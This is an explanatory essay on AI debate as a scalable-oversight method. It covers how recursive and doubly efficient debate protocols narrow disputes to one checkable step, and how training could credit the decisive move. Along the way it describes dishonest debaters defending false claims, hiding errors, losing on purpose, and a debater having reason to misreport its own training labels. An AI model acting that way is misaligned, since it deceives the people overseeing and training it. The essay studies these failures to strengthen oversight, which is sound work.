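# Locating the decisive step in recursive and doubly efficient AI debate

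## How a debate trains its debaters, and what it means to find the decisive move

AI debate is a proposed way of training AI systems on questions whose answers a human supervisor cannot check unaided. Two models argue, a judge decides which of them won, and the verdict is used to train both. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Two later versions, recursive debate and doubly efficient debate, add rules that narrow the argument until one small claim or one step of a computation remains, and the judge checks only that. These rules might also identify the move that won or lost the debate, so that training could act on that move and leave the others alone. Whether they do depends on how the original game works and on how a verdict changes the debaters.

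### The 2018 game

Two debaters, Alice and Bob in the paper's examples, see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge, a human or a weaker model in a human's place, reads the question, the answers and every statement in order, then names the winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Irving and colleagues proposed training the debaters by self-play, with one network on both sides, because self-play had already produced superhuman Go programs. After training, the system can give its opening answer without debating.

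The hope rests on the paper's claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, a debater who lies will lose, and honesty becomes the best strategy. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question to be settled case by case. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language account from the same month, adds that self-play is not guaranteed to reach optimal play or correct statements.

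The paper's example is the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind, and resigns. The debaters don't go through the beaches, the February temperatures or the merits of Hawaii. A debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through loses, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska.

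All the possible statements, replies and replies to replies form a tree. The full reason for the right answer is the whole tree, which is far too large to show to anyone, and a debate follows a single path through it. That path is evidence about the rest of the tree only because strong players chose the branch that was worst for their opponent at every turn. A claim that is unrefuted at the end has therefore met the best objection the opponent could find. Similarly, the best first move in Go depends on every possible continuation, but one game between strong players is evidence about it.

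Irving and colleagues make this precise by replacing the human judge with a fast algorithm H. In a debate of two statements about a question q, Alice can win if there is a statement x such that H(q, x, y) comes out in her favour for every reply y. In longer debates, each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to this condition. If both debaters play perfectly, debates of moderate length can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it runs. The same reasoning lets two debaters repeatedly halve the disputed part of a long calculation until they disagree about one step.

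The paper contains no trained debaters, though. In its one experiment, two players took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier that received no other input. When both players had to commit to a digit in advance, the honest player won 88.9% of the six-pixel games. The classifier alone, given six random pixels, was right 59.4% of the time. A search program chose each move by trying thousands of continuations, so there was no need to decide how losing a debate should change a debater.

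### One reward for every turn

A debater is a policy: given the record so far, it assigns a probability to each statement it could make next. Policy-gradient training plays a debate to the end and then shifts the policy's parameters θ, so that the statements it made become more likely after a win and less likely after a loss:

Δθ ∝ R · [ ∇ log π(a₁ | s₁) + ∇ log π(a₂ | s₂) + … + ∇ log π(aₙ | sₙ) ]

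Here a₁ to aₙ are one debater's statements, s₁ to sₙ are the records they responded to, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave to statement a given record s. Moving the parameters in the direction of a ∇ log π term makes that statement more probable. R is a terminal reward, given once at the end of the episode, and is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Because R is outside the bracket, it multiplies every turn's gradient equally.

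*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) trained AlphaGo's move-picking network by self-play. The reward was zero until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and this result was applied to each move of the game. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same rule to language models that play tic-tac-toe, a small poker game and a negotiation game against themselves. It also subtracts a running average of each role's reward, which steadies the training; without it, the models stopped writing out any reasoning after 200 steps. Even with this correction, the reward is still one number per player per game.

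Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much to reinforce or discourage each move in an episode, given the outcome. Marvin Minsky raised it in 1961. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a tiny maze in which only the first step determines whether the agent gets the reward. Every later step is part of some optimal route but has no effect on whether the agent gets the reward, yet a reward given at the end reinforces all of these steps.

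Language models face this problem at the level of both turns and tokens, because each turn is a long string of tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, points out that one final reward leaves it unclear which tokens were responsible. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the problem, calls assigning credit uniformly a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter episodes. In long episodes, a wrong action at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

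The usual way to assign credit better is to use the advantage of a move, which measures how much better the debater's prospects are after the move than expected before it. The advantage is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the average final reward from the record s when the players carry on as they usually do, and Q(s, a) is the same average once the debater has made statement a. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) explains that the advantage is the natural multiplier for each turn's gradient because it makes a statement more probable exactly when the statement was better than the policy's default. Nobody knows the true advantage, so trainers have to estimate it.

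### The decisive move

The advantage depends on how good the present players are. Board games also offer a stricter standard, the value of a position under perfect play, which is the result if neither side makes a mistake from there on. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) used this value to study chess errors in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*. They took positions with at most six pieces, which computers have solved, and counted a move as a blunder if and only if it worsened the perfect-play result for the player who made it. Some available move always preserves the value, because the value is the result that the best move achieves. Under this definition, a player in a lost position cannot blunder, because the result cannot get any worse.

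The definition carries over to debate if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same record and never declares a draw. The perfect-play value at each point is then +1 if Alice would win with both sides playing perfectly from there, and −1 if Bob would. A decisive move is one that changes this value. Only a mistake can do that, and it always turns a winning position into a losing one for the debater who made it. A brilliant refutation is therefore never decisive in this sense, because it only preserves a win that was already available. A debate can contain several decisive moves, for example if Alice makes a mistake that gives Bob a winning position and Bob then makes one that gives it back.

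A real judge may not give the same verdict every time. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, collected eight separate votes from a language-model judge on each debate and rewarded Alice with the fraction that went her way. With such a judge, the value lies on a scale from 0 to 1, so a move can be more or less decisive.

If Bali survives every objection in the vacation debate, then Alice lost with her first answer, "Alaska". Her weak point about the passport didn't change the outcome, because her position was already lost. Yet the last question the judge has to decide is how long it takes to get a passport.

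An invented six-turn debate illustrates the difference with numbers. Alice has to defend an invoice for £510, which is £10 too high because the distance-based part of the delivery charge should be £60, not £70. Once Bob disputes a part of the bill, the debate must stay within that part, and the judge checks only the final item. Suppose that Alice's statements are fixed and that Bob has two choices to make. At this stage of training, he picks the part containing the error with probability one half each time, and he wins only if he chooses correctly both times.

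| Turn | Statement | Winner under perfect play from here | Terminal reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice: the total is £400 for goods plus £110 for delivery | Bob | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | Bob: the delivery charge is wrong | Bob | −1 | +½ |
| 3 | Alice: delivery is £40 for weight plus £70 for distance | Bob | +1 | 0 |
| 4 | Bob: the weight charge is wrong | Alice | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | Alice: 20 kg at £2 a kilogram makes £40 | Alice | +1 | 0 |
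| 6 | Bob: the parcel weighed less than 20 kg | Alice | −1 | 0 |

The judge looks up the weight, finds 20 kg, and rules for Alice. Bob's choice at turn 4 is the only mistake. Before turn 2 he had one chance in four of winning, an expected reward of −½. His correct choice at turn 2 raised that to 0, and his wrong choice at turn 4 dropped it to −1. But the terminal reward discourages the good choice at turn 2 as strongly as the mistake at turn 4, and it reinforces Alice's false accounts of the bill at turns 1 and 3.

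The training signal is more accurate when averaged over many debates than in this single one. When Bob picks correctly at turn 2, the final reward averages 0, and when he picks wrongly it is always −1, so training gradually makes the correct choice more likely. Whatever Bob says at turn 6 in this lost position earns the same −1, so the updates there cancel out on average. Schulman and colleagues explain that, in general, the total reward gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the correct gradient. The noise grows with the length of the episode because the effect of each action is mixed up with the effects of the actions before and after it. Uniform credit therefore slows learning more than it misdirects it, and a protocol that could single out turn 4 would need far fewer debates.

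The two measures can also give different results. If a debater in a lost position finds a lie that the present opponent can't answer, the move has a large positive advantage but leaves the perfect-play value unchanged. Anderson and colleagues mention a similar case in chess, where two moves lead to the same result under perfect play but one sets the opponent a much harder problem. Training on advantage would reinforce the lie until the opponent learned to answer it. Training on perfect-play value would avoid this, but nobody can compute that value outside small solved games. Silver and colleagues wanted it for Go but instead estimated the outcome of games between copies of their strongest policy.

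Research on teams of cooperating AI agents uses a similar term in a slightly different sense. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call an error decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps follow correctly, would turn the team's failure into success. If there are several such errors, they blame the earliest. This rule is reasonable for a team, but in a contest it can pick the wrong turn, because the opponent may have made a later mistake that put the eventual loser back in a winning position. For the paper, three experts spent about 84 hours annotating 184 failures, and were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their first labels.

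### Finding, checking and crediting

Three questions apply to every debate protocol, and they are easy to run together.

Whether a player can find the error depends on the debaters' abilities. A rule that lets Bob point at any line of the bill doesn't help unless Bob knows, or can work out, that the fault lies in the distance charge.

A judge can check a move locally if the judge can reach a verdict by looking at only a small part of the argument. This was possible in the invoice debate because the judge needed only one weight and one rate.

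A training signal gives local credit if its reward applies only to the responsible move. Whether it does so depends on the training rule, which the rules of the debate may not specify. Kenton and colleagues, for example, give Alice's rebuttal the same reward as her original solution, but they update the model on only one turn in each debate. They choose that turn at random, so it need not be the responsible one.

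Being able to check a step locally does not imply being able to assign credit locally. The judge of the invoice made no error, because the weight charge was correct and was the only thing still in dispute. The mistake was Bob's decision to dispute it, which checking 20 × £2 more carefully would not reveal. Irving and colleagues make a related observation about Go. An amateur can apply the rules, count the score and say who won, but still have little idea which moves were mistakes, even with the whole game in view.

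Irving and colleagues compare debate with amplification, a method in which a human splits a question into subquestions and a model learns from each step. They note that the feedback in debate concerns the whole game, though they think either method could be adjusted. They also sketch a version of debate with a fresh pair of agents at every step, each pair judged on its own exchange, so that the Alice of step 7 has no reason to defend a false statement by the Alice of step 2. This would come much closer to local credit, but the judge would have to decide whether a statement in the middle of a debate was good or bad, which they warn may be much harder than judging the whole debate.

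## Halving a disputed computation until one step remains

In the invoice debate, Bob lost because he disputed the wrong part of a bill. He faces the same problem on a larger scale in a long computation, which may have millions of steps. He has to choose one half of the computation, then one half of that, and so on until one step is left for the judge.

Irving and colleagues describe a simple version in which the debaters count prime numbers. Alice states how many primes there are below a large number x, and how many of those are below x/2. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half of the range must also be wrong, because the two counts add up to the total. Bob names the half whose count he thinks is wrong, Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until the range contains a single number. The judge then tests whether that number is prime. If x is 2ⁿ, the debate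 takes about n rounds, and apart from the one test the judge only adds and subtracts. Alice's best strategy is to give the right total at the start, since Bob then has no winning reply.

The same method works for any step-by-step simulation in which no step involves chance. But the debaters may need the unlimited computing power that Irving and colleagues allow them. To know which half is wrong, Bob must be able to count the primes in a range of 2ⁿ⁻¹ numbers.

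### The midpoint protocol

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits the honest debater's computing power as well as the judge's. It calls a debate doubly efficient if the honest debater can win with little more work than it takes to solve the problem, while the judge does far less. The dishonest debater may still have unlimited computing power.

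Their basic protocol concerns a machine M that takes T steps on an input x. For a language model, M could be a set of written instructions. Some of its steps may be questions to the oracle, which stands in for human judgement. A configuration of M is a snapshot of everything that affects the rest of the run, such as the contents of its memory and its place in the instructions. Alice claims that M, starting from x, reaches a particular final configuration after T steps, and Bob disputes this. Each round then goes as follows:

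1. Alice states the configuration halfway through the disputed stretch.
2. Bob says which half is false: the run from the start to her midpoint, or the run from her midpoint to the end.
3. The half that Bob accuses becomes the disputed stretch for the next round.

The stretch halves each time, so one step remains after log₂ T rounds, which is about 20 rounds for a million steps. The judge carries out this step from the configuration that Alice gave before it, and checks whether the result is the configuration she gave after it. If it is, Alice wins. (The paper's boxed summary of the protocol sends the debate into the half that Bob did not accuse. This must be a slip, because the proof works only for the accused half.)

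Theorem 5.1 of the paper applies to any yes-or-no problem that M can decide in T steps with S units of memory. Up to constant factors, an honest debater needs time T log T, and the judge needs time S log T and a fixed number of questions to the oracle. The debater's time includes the factor log T because M's position in its memory takes about log T bits to write down, so simulating a single step can take that long. The judge spends most of the time reading Alice's midpoints, each of which may be as large as the whole memory. The protocol therefore saves the judge little reading if a computation uses nearly as much memory as it has steps. It still reduces the need for human judgement, because the one step the judge carries out contains at most one question to the oracle, however many the full run contained.

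Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this with the best known protocol for a single untrusted prover with no opponent. That protocol is much more complex, and its checking time grows with S² instead of S. It also doesn't apply when the computation queries a black box such as human judgement.

### Why a false claim leaves a false half

The theorem requires the honest side to win every time, whether that is Alice or Bob. An honest Alice runs M once, keeps the transcript and reads the true midpoint from it in each round. Both halves are then true whatever Bob says, so the judge finds the last step correct.

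Suppose Alice falsely claims that M gets from configuration z to configuration z′ in t steps, and gives a as the midpoint. At least one half of her claim must be false, because if M got from z to a in t/2 steps and from a to z′ in another t/2, it would get from z to z′ in t steps. Bob can find a false half by running M for t/2 steps from each of z and a, and comparing the results with a and z′. The half he accuses is another false claim, so the same reasoning applies in every later round until one false step remains, which the judge rejects.

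This argument also gives the perfect-play value at every point. Before Alice states a midpoint, she is winning if the disputed claim is true. Once she has stated it, she is winning only if both halves are true. So Alice makes a decisive mistake when she gives a wrong midpoint for a true claim, and Bob makes one when he accuses a true half when the other half is false. A wrong opening claim is also a decisive mistake if Alice could have given the correct answer.

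### A sum of eight numbers

Suppose M adds the numbers 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6 one at a time. The correct running totals are 3, 4, 8, 9, 14, 23, 25 and 31. Alice claims that the sum is 32 and that the total after four numbers is 10, when it is actually 9. The first half of her claim is false, but the second half is true because the last four numbers add up to 22, and 10 + 22 = 32.

The table shows how the debate can continue after each of Bob's possible choices. An entry such as "4 → 10" is the claim that the total goes from 4 to 10 over the numbers listed.

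| Stage | Bob first accuses the first half | Bob first accuses the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's opening claim | 0 → 32 over all eight (false) | 0 → 32 over all eight (false) |
| Her midpoint in round 1 | 10 after four numbers | 10 after four numbers |
| Claim that Bob disputes | 0 → 10 over 3, 1, 4, 1 (false) | 10 → 32 over 5, 9, 2, 6 (true) |
| Her midpoint in round 2 | 4 after two numbers | 24 after six numbers |
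| Claim that Bob disputes | 4 → 10 over 4, 1 (false) | 24 → 32 over 2, 6 (true) |
| Her midpoint in round 3 | 8 after three numbers | 26 after seven numbers |
| Step that the judge checks | 8 + 1 = 10 (false) | 26 + 6 = 32 (true) |
| Winner | Bob | Alice |

In the left-hand debate, Bob picks the false half in all three rounds and the judge catches the error. In the right-hand debate, he picks the true half in the first round. None of the totals 10, 24, 26 and 32 occurs in the correct sum, but the dispute is now only about what follows if the total is 10 after four numbers. Given that starting point, everything Alice says after that is correct, so she wins even though her answer is wrong.

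Bob has to choose correctly in every round. Alice can always arrange for exactly one half to be false, for instance by giving the true midpoint, which puts the whole error into the second half. If Bob guesses, he has a one in two chance of choosing correctly in each round, and he reaches the false step with probability 1/T, which is one in eight for this sum and about one in a million for a computation of a million steps. Early in training, Bob might therefore lose almost every debate about a long false computation and learn almost nothing from losing, as at the last turn of the invoice debate.

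### What the verdict reveals

If the last step is true, either Alice was honest throughout, or in some round one half was false and Bob accused the other half. The judge can't tell which of these happened or, in the second case, in which round Bob chose wrongly. In the sum, Bob chose wrongly in round 1, but the judge sees only the last addition, 26 + 6 = 32, which is correct.

A false last step is more informative, because it proves that Alice made a false statement somewhere, though not that her answer was wrong. Suppose she opens with the correct total, 31, but then gives 10 as the total after four numbers. Both halves are now false, since 10 + 22 is not 31. Bob accuses the first half, Alice gives 4 and then 8 as her next midpoints, and the judge again rejects 8 + 1 = 10.

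From the second round on, this debate is identical to the left-hand one in the table, but the decisive moves are different. When Alice opened with 32, that claim was the decisive move, because no midpoint could then have saved her against a perfect Bob. When she opened with 31, she was in a winning position until she gave 10 as the midpoint. The judge checks the same false addition in both debates, but that addition is not the decisive move in either.

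A terminal reward based on this verdict has the same faults as in the invoice debate. It reinforces Alice's false total in the right-hand debate and discourages her correct midpoints, 4 and 8, in the left-hand one.

The theory avoids the ambiguity by assuming that one side plays correctly. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) use nearly the same game to let a weak learner add up a function over 2ᵈ points. One prover states the total and the totals for two halves, the other names a half whose total is false, and after d rounds the learner looks up the function at a single point. The provers then swap roles and play again. If one of them is honest, its claims pass the check and any false total from the other fails, so the learner knows which total to believe. Canetti and colleagues add that such guarantees often seem to hold when both provers are strategic and have opposing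 goals. But wanting to win doesn't help Bob if he can't tell which half is false, and in self-play there may be no competent side until training has already gone well.

### Finding the decisive move afterwards

Anyone who can run M can locate the decisive moves from the debate record. For each disputed claim, they start M from the claim's first configuration and run it to the end of the stretch the claim covers, noting the configuration halfway. This shows whether the claim was true and whether Alice's midpoint was right. If the claim was true but the midpoint was wrong, Alice made a decisive mistake. If the claim was false or the midpoint was wrong, but the half Bob chose is true, Bob made a decisive mistake.

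The first disputed stretch has T steps, the next has T/2, and so on down to the single step at the end. When T is a power of two, the total is

T + T/2 + T/4 + … + 1 = 2T − 1

For the sum of eight numbers, this takes 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 additions. In the right-hand debate, the first rerun gives 31 where Alice claimed 32, and 9 at the midpoint where she claimed 10. The second rerun starts from her 10, adds the last four numbers and reaches 32, as she claimed. Bob therefore made the wrong choice in round 1. The remaining reruns match Alice's later midpoints, so no later move was decisive.

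This takes less computation than running M twice, which is feasible for a debater but not for the judge. A judge with time for 2T steps could have run M directly, without a debate.

The honest Bob in the proof of Theorem 5.1 does much the same work during the debate. In each round he reruns both halves before choosing one, which takes fewer than 2T steps over the whole debate. A Bob who always did this correctly would make no mistakes to label, so the labels would be more useful for training a Bob who picks a half by quick judgement, with the slow rerun providing the correct choice. This assumes that a rerun is possible, which is not the case for arguments whose flaw neither debater can find.

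They would also add to the method. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose training by self-play on the zero-sum game, where each side's payoff depends only on the judge's verdict. The protocol lets a strong model find the decisive move with little computation, but it doesn't include a step that finds the move or a rule that rewards it.

The labels are less reliable when the computation depends on human judgement. During a debate, the models predict how a person would answer the oracle's questions, and the judge asks a person only the question in the last step. A debater doing the rerun would use predictions throughout, so a wrong prediction could lead it to blame the wrong round. People could answer every question in the rerun instead, but this could take up to 2T − 1 answers, while the debate needed only one. The trainer would also need some way to check the labels, because a debater whose reward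 depended on its own labels would have a reason to misreport them.

### Two servers and a referee

Cryptographers used a similar search before anyone proposed AI debate. In *Refereed delegation of computation*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) consider a client with a weak computer who has several servers run the same program. The client is guaranteed the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest. They built a prototype for Windows programs and tested it on live cloud servers.

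If two servers report different results, their runs must have diverged at some step. A referee, who can be the client, finds that step by repeatedly halving the computation. Both servers report the program's state at the midpoint. If the states differ, the search moves to the first half, and if they match, it moves to the second. The search ends when it reaches a single step where the servers agree on the state before it but not on the state after it. The referee runs that step and can then name a server that got it wrong. To keep messages short, the servers send a hash of each state, which is a small fingerprint that nobody can feasibly forge.

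Here the servers' reported states determine which half is searched. An honest Bob would report 9 after four numbers where Alice reports 10, so the search would go to the first half and end at the fourth addition, 8 + 1. Because an honest server's states are all correct, the state both servers agree on before the disputed step is also correct, and the referee has found a real error in the other server's record. In the midpoint protocol, Bob only has to point at a half, and if he points at the wrong one, he has made no false calculation for the judge to find.

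*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to neural network training. It finds the training step at which two runs diverge, then the first operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication, where they differ. The referee recomputes only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The method requires honest servers to produce identical results, but different chips can add the same numbers in different orders, which can change the rounding. Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that fixes the order of addition to prevent this.

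The servers also have to repeat parts of the training to supply the intermediate states. If they save N checkpoints at each level of the search, they repeat a fraction 1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … of the original run, which is under 6% for N = 20 and under 1.1% for N = 100. For a model with 8 billion parameters, however, saving 100 checkpoints takes a few terabytes of storage, compared with a few hundred gigabytes for 20. A debater could also use saved checkpoints to reduce the computation needed to label a debate, but only for stretches that start from a true configuration, because a run that starts from Alice's false 10 is not part of the correct computation.

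As in debate, the guarantee depends on one party being honest. Arun and colleagues explain that if all the servers are dishonest, the referee still exposes all but one of them and then accepts the last one's wrong output. Suppose two servers both record a running total of 10 after four numbers and 26 after seven, but one ends at 32 and the other at 33. They disagree only about the last addition, so the referee rejects 26 + 6 = 33, accepts 32 as the sum, and never checks the earlier step where both servers wrote 8 + 1 = 10.

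A server that claims the right answer can still lose. Nehab and Teixeira (2022) ran into this problem in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* while designing a way to settle disputes on blockchains, where anyone can join under any number of names. A dishonest party can commit to the correct final result and then lose on purpose by giving false states during the search. In the sum, Bob could claim the correct total of 31 but agree with Alice that the total was 10 after four numbers, 24 after six and 26 after seven. The search then narrows the dispute to the last addition, the referee finds that 26 + 6 = 32, and Alice wins. A poorly trained Bob could lose the same way by accident. So an honest party can't safely let another party defend the answer they share. Nehab and Teixeira solve the problem by making every party commit to all its intermediate states before the search begins.

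## Writing out every step and letting the opponent name one

In the second protocol of the doubly efficient debate paper, Alice also commits to every step in advance by writing out the whole computation transcript. Bob then has one move to dispute it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the transcript as a list of T entries. Entry t records what the machine M wrote at step t, and the last entry is M's output. The debate has three stages:

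1. Alice writes what she says is the transcript of M on the input.
2. Bob names one entry that he thinks is wrong, together with the earlier entries that M would have read to produce it.
3. The judge reads only those entries, carries out the one step and compares the result with what Alice wrote. If they match, Alice wins. If not, Bob wins.

Suppose Alice again claims that 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6 add up to 32, and she makes her only mistake when adding the fourth number.

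| Entry | Alice's total | Correct total | Follows from her previous entry? | Winner if Bob names it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | Yes | Alice |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | Yes | Alice |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | Yes | Alice |
| 4 | 10 | 9 | No | Bob |
| 5 | 15 | 14 | Yes | Alice |
| 6 | 24 | 23 | Yes | Alice |
| 7 | 26 | 25 | Yes | Alice |
| 8 | 32 | 31 | Yes | Alice |

Bob loses if he names any of the last four entries, although all four differ from the correct totals. The judge tests whether an entry follows from the entries before it, not whether it belongs to the correct transcript. An honest Bob therefore runs M once, compares his transcript with Alice's, and names the first entry where they differ. The entries before that one are correct, so it can't follow from them. An honest Alice also runs M once, and her transcript passes the check whichever entry Bob names.

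Theorem 5.3 of the paper applies to any yes-or-no problem that M can decide in T steps. Up to constant factors, an honest debater needs time T log T, as in the midpoint protocol. The judge asks the oracle a fixed number of questions and needs time l log T, where l is the length of a question. The judge's time no longer depends on how much memory M uses, because Alice doesn't send snapshots of the whole memory. The factor log T comes from the entries' addresses, which are about 20 bits long in a transcript of a million steps.

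The proof assumes that Bob names the right earlier entries. A dishonest Bob might name an outdated one to make a correct step look wrong. One remedy is to use a machine that accesses its memory in a fixed order, so the judge can work out the right entries from t alone.

### Cross-examination

The judge saves this time only if the rules allow most of the transcript to go unread. Brown-Cohen and colleagues include this permission in their definition of cross-examination, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) brought into AI debate in *Writeup*. Under the definition, the judge and both debaters may also question fresh copies of either debater, which can't communicate with each other. A trainer can easily arrange this with language models by running a second copy, or by removing the earlier messages of the debate from the model's context and asking again.

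A copy that hasn't seen the debate can't adjust its answer to fit what Alice or Bob said earlier, so a lie is harder to keep consistent. For debaters with unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends the problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. The write-out protocol needs only permission to read selectively, but fresh copies become necessary once human judgements are noisy.

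### What one check labels

Bob makes only one choice, so the policy-gradient formula has one term for him, and his reward applies to that choice alone. He loses only if he names the wrong entry or if Alice's transcript has no false entry to name. In the midpoint protocol, by contrast, a Bob who chose correctly in 19 rounds and wrongly in one would receive −1 for all 20 choices.

The error is no easier to find, though, because a Bob who guesses still has a 1/T chance of naming a single false step. A language model would probably reason for thousands of tokens before naming an entry, and a terminal reward would credit all of those tokens equally. The protocol removes the need to divide credit between Bob's turns, but credit must still be divided among the tokens within his one turn.

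Alice also makes only one statement, but it has T entries. When the judge rejects one, the trainer learns that this entry is an error and has no reason to penalize the later entries that Alice correctly computed from it. In the sum, a trainer could discourage the 10 without discouraging 15, 24, 26 and 32. Comparing her transcript with the correct one would mark all five as wrong, and a terminal reward would discourage all eight entries.

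Whether the rejected entry is also the decisive move depends on when Alice commits to an answer. If she commits only at the last entry, the first false entry is decisive, because until then she could still have finished a correct transcript. But Bob may name a later error. Suppose Alice writes 31 instead of 32 as her last total, so that a second mistake cancels the first. Bob can win by naming entry 8, since 26 + 6 is not 31, but Alice's position was already lost at entry 4.

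In the paper's version, Alice has to argue for "yes". If the correct answer is "no", she starts in a losing position, because every transcript that ends in "yes" must contain a false entry. Discouraging the entry that Bob found might then just teach her to hide the error somewhere else. The label is more useful for teaching her to compute correctly if she can also answer "no".

A step that the judge upholds provides much less information. If Bob names entry 6, the judge confirms that 15 + 9 = 24 and Alice wins. The trainer learns only that entry 6 follows from entry 5, yet a terminal reward reinforces all eight entries, including the false one. An uncontested transcript provides no labels. This is the normal case after training, when Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that people judge nothing and trust Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw.

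A trainer who wants more labels could compare each entry with the entries it depends on. Labelling a whole transcript this way takes T single-step checks, about half the work of tracing a midpoint debate. Steps that involve human judgement raise the same difficulty as they do in tracing a midpoint debate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe their protocols as a type of process-based feedback, which supervises a model's reasoning and not only its final answer. The description fits because Alice can lose even if she reaches the correct total of 31 through two cancelling errors, whereas feedback on the outcome alone would reward her.

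As in the midpoint protocol, however, the reward is still a single number that depends only on the verdict, and the paper has no rule for dividing it among the entries of a transcript. The theorems show that the honest side has an efficient winning strategy, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that if training succeeds, it should produce a model that can argue honestly for the correct answer. The theorems don't cover how training would find that strategy, which depends on how well the learner can tell good entries from bad ones.

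### When people disagree about a step

So far the oracle has always given the same answer to the same question. People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also model a judgement as the answer of a randomly chosen person. The oracle then answers "yes" to each question with some probability, so M's output is random too. They require M to output "yes" with probability above 2/3 when "yes" is correct and below 1/3 when it isn't.

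Their example is a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher gives the debaters a plan:

1. Search the literature for studies of caffeine and learning in college students.
2. Leave out any study with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomized trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks.
3. Combine the results with a random effects model, a standard method for pooling studies whose true effects may differ.
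4. Use meta-regression to look for the sources of those differences.

This plan is the machine M. Whether a study has a "clear" flaw is a matter of judgement, so each such decision is a question to the oracle. When Alice reaches one of these decisions, the debate goes as follows:

1. Alice states the probability that a person would call the study clearly flawed, say 3/4.
2. Alice asks a fresh copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a fresh copy of Alice for another. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.62 and 0.81 give 0.43.
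3. Because 0.43 is below 0.75, the transcript records the study as flawed and Alice leaves it out. A result above 0.75 would have kept it in.
4. Bob either lets the debate continue or aborts it.

Without the joint draw, Alice could record "flawed" for every study that hurt her case and defend each decision by saying that many people would agree. Neither debater can control the sum alone, because it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 as long as one of the two numbers is random and independent of the other.

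If Bob aborts, the judge puts the question about that one study to many people. Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 3/4; otherwise Bob wins. The debate then ends without completing the meta-analysis. If Bob never aborts, the last entry of the transcript decides the winner. Irving (2023) posted the central part of this protocol in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* as code in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In each round, the program either draws the next bit using Alice's probability or, if Bob rejects that probability, calls the judge and stops.

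The judge checks Alice's stated probability, not the decision that followed from it. Leaving the study out was not a mistake, since an honest draw can either leave it out or keep it in. An abort can therefore give the trainer a precise label, such as that Alice predicted 75% when only 60% of people agreed.

Debates without an abort give a noisier signal than before. Theorem 6.2 guarantees only that an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 when the answer is "yes", and that any Alice wins with probability at most 2/5 when it is "no". A debater who does everything right could lose two debates in five through unlucky draws, and the terminal reward would then discourage a transcript full of accurate probabilities. A single draw that removes an important study may change the likely winner even though neither debater has made a mistake. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict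 reduces the effect of luck, but raising a 3/5 chance to 95% would take about 65 debates.

### Errors too small to blame

Noisy judgements also make it possible for Alice to cheat without making any single important mistake. Suppose the plan is to answer "yes" if at least one of 1,000 studies shows a clear benefit from caffeine, and suppose that no person would say this of any of them. The correct probability is 0 every time, so the correct answer is "no". Alice states a probability of 0.001 every time. The chance that at least one draw comes out "yes" is

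1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.632

Alice wins about 63% of these debates if Bob doesn't abort, although she would never win with an accurate transcript. Correcting any one of her statements would lower her chance of winning only from 63.23% to 63.19%. The wrong result comes from all 1,000 errors together, so there is no decisive step for Bob to name or for training to discourage.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that errors of order 1/T in the oracle's probabilities can add up in this way over T steps. They exclude the problem by assuming that M is K-Lipschitz. For an oracle O, this means that for every input x and every other oracle O′,

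|P[Mᴼ(x) = 1] − P[Mᴼ′(x) = 1]| < K · max |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|

where the maximum is over all questions z, and 1 stands for "yes". If no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final output changes by less than Kδ. In the plan with 1,000 studies, a change of 0.001 in each answer moved the output by 0.632, so K must be more than 632. A plan that picks one study at random and asks a person about it has a K of about 1, because the same change would move its output by at most 0.001.

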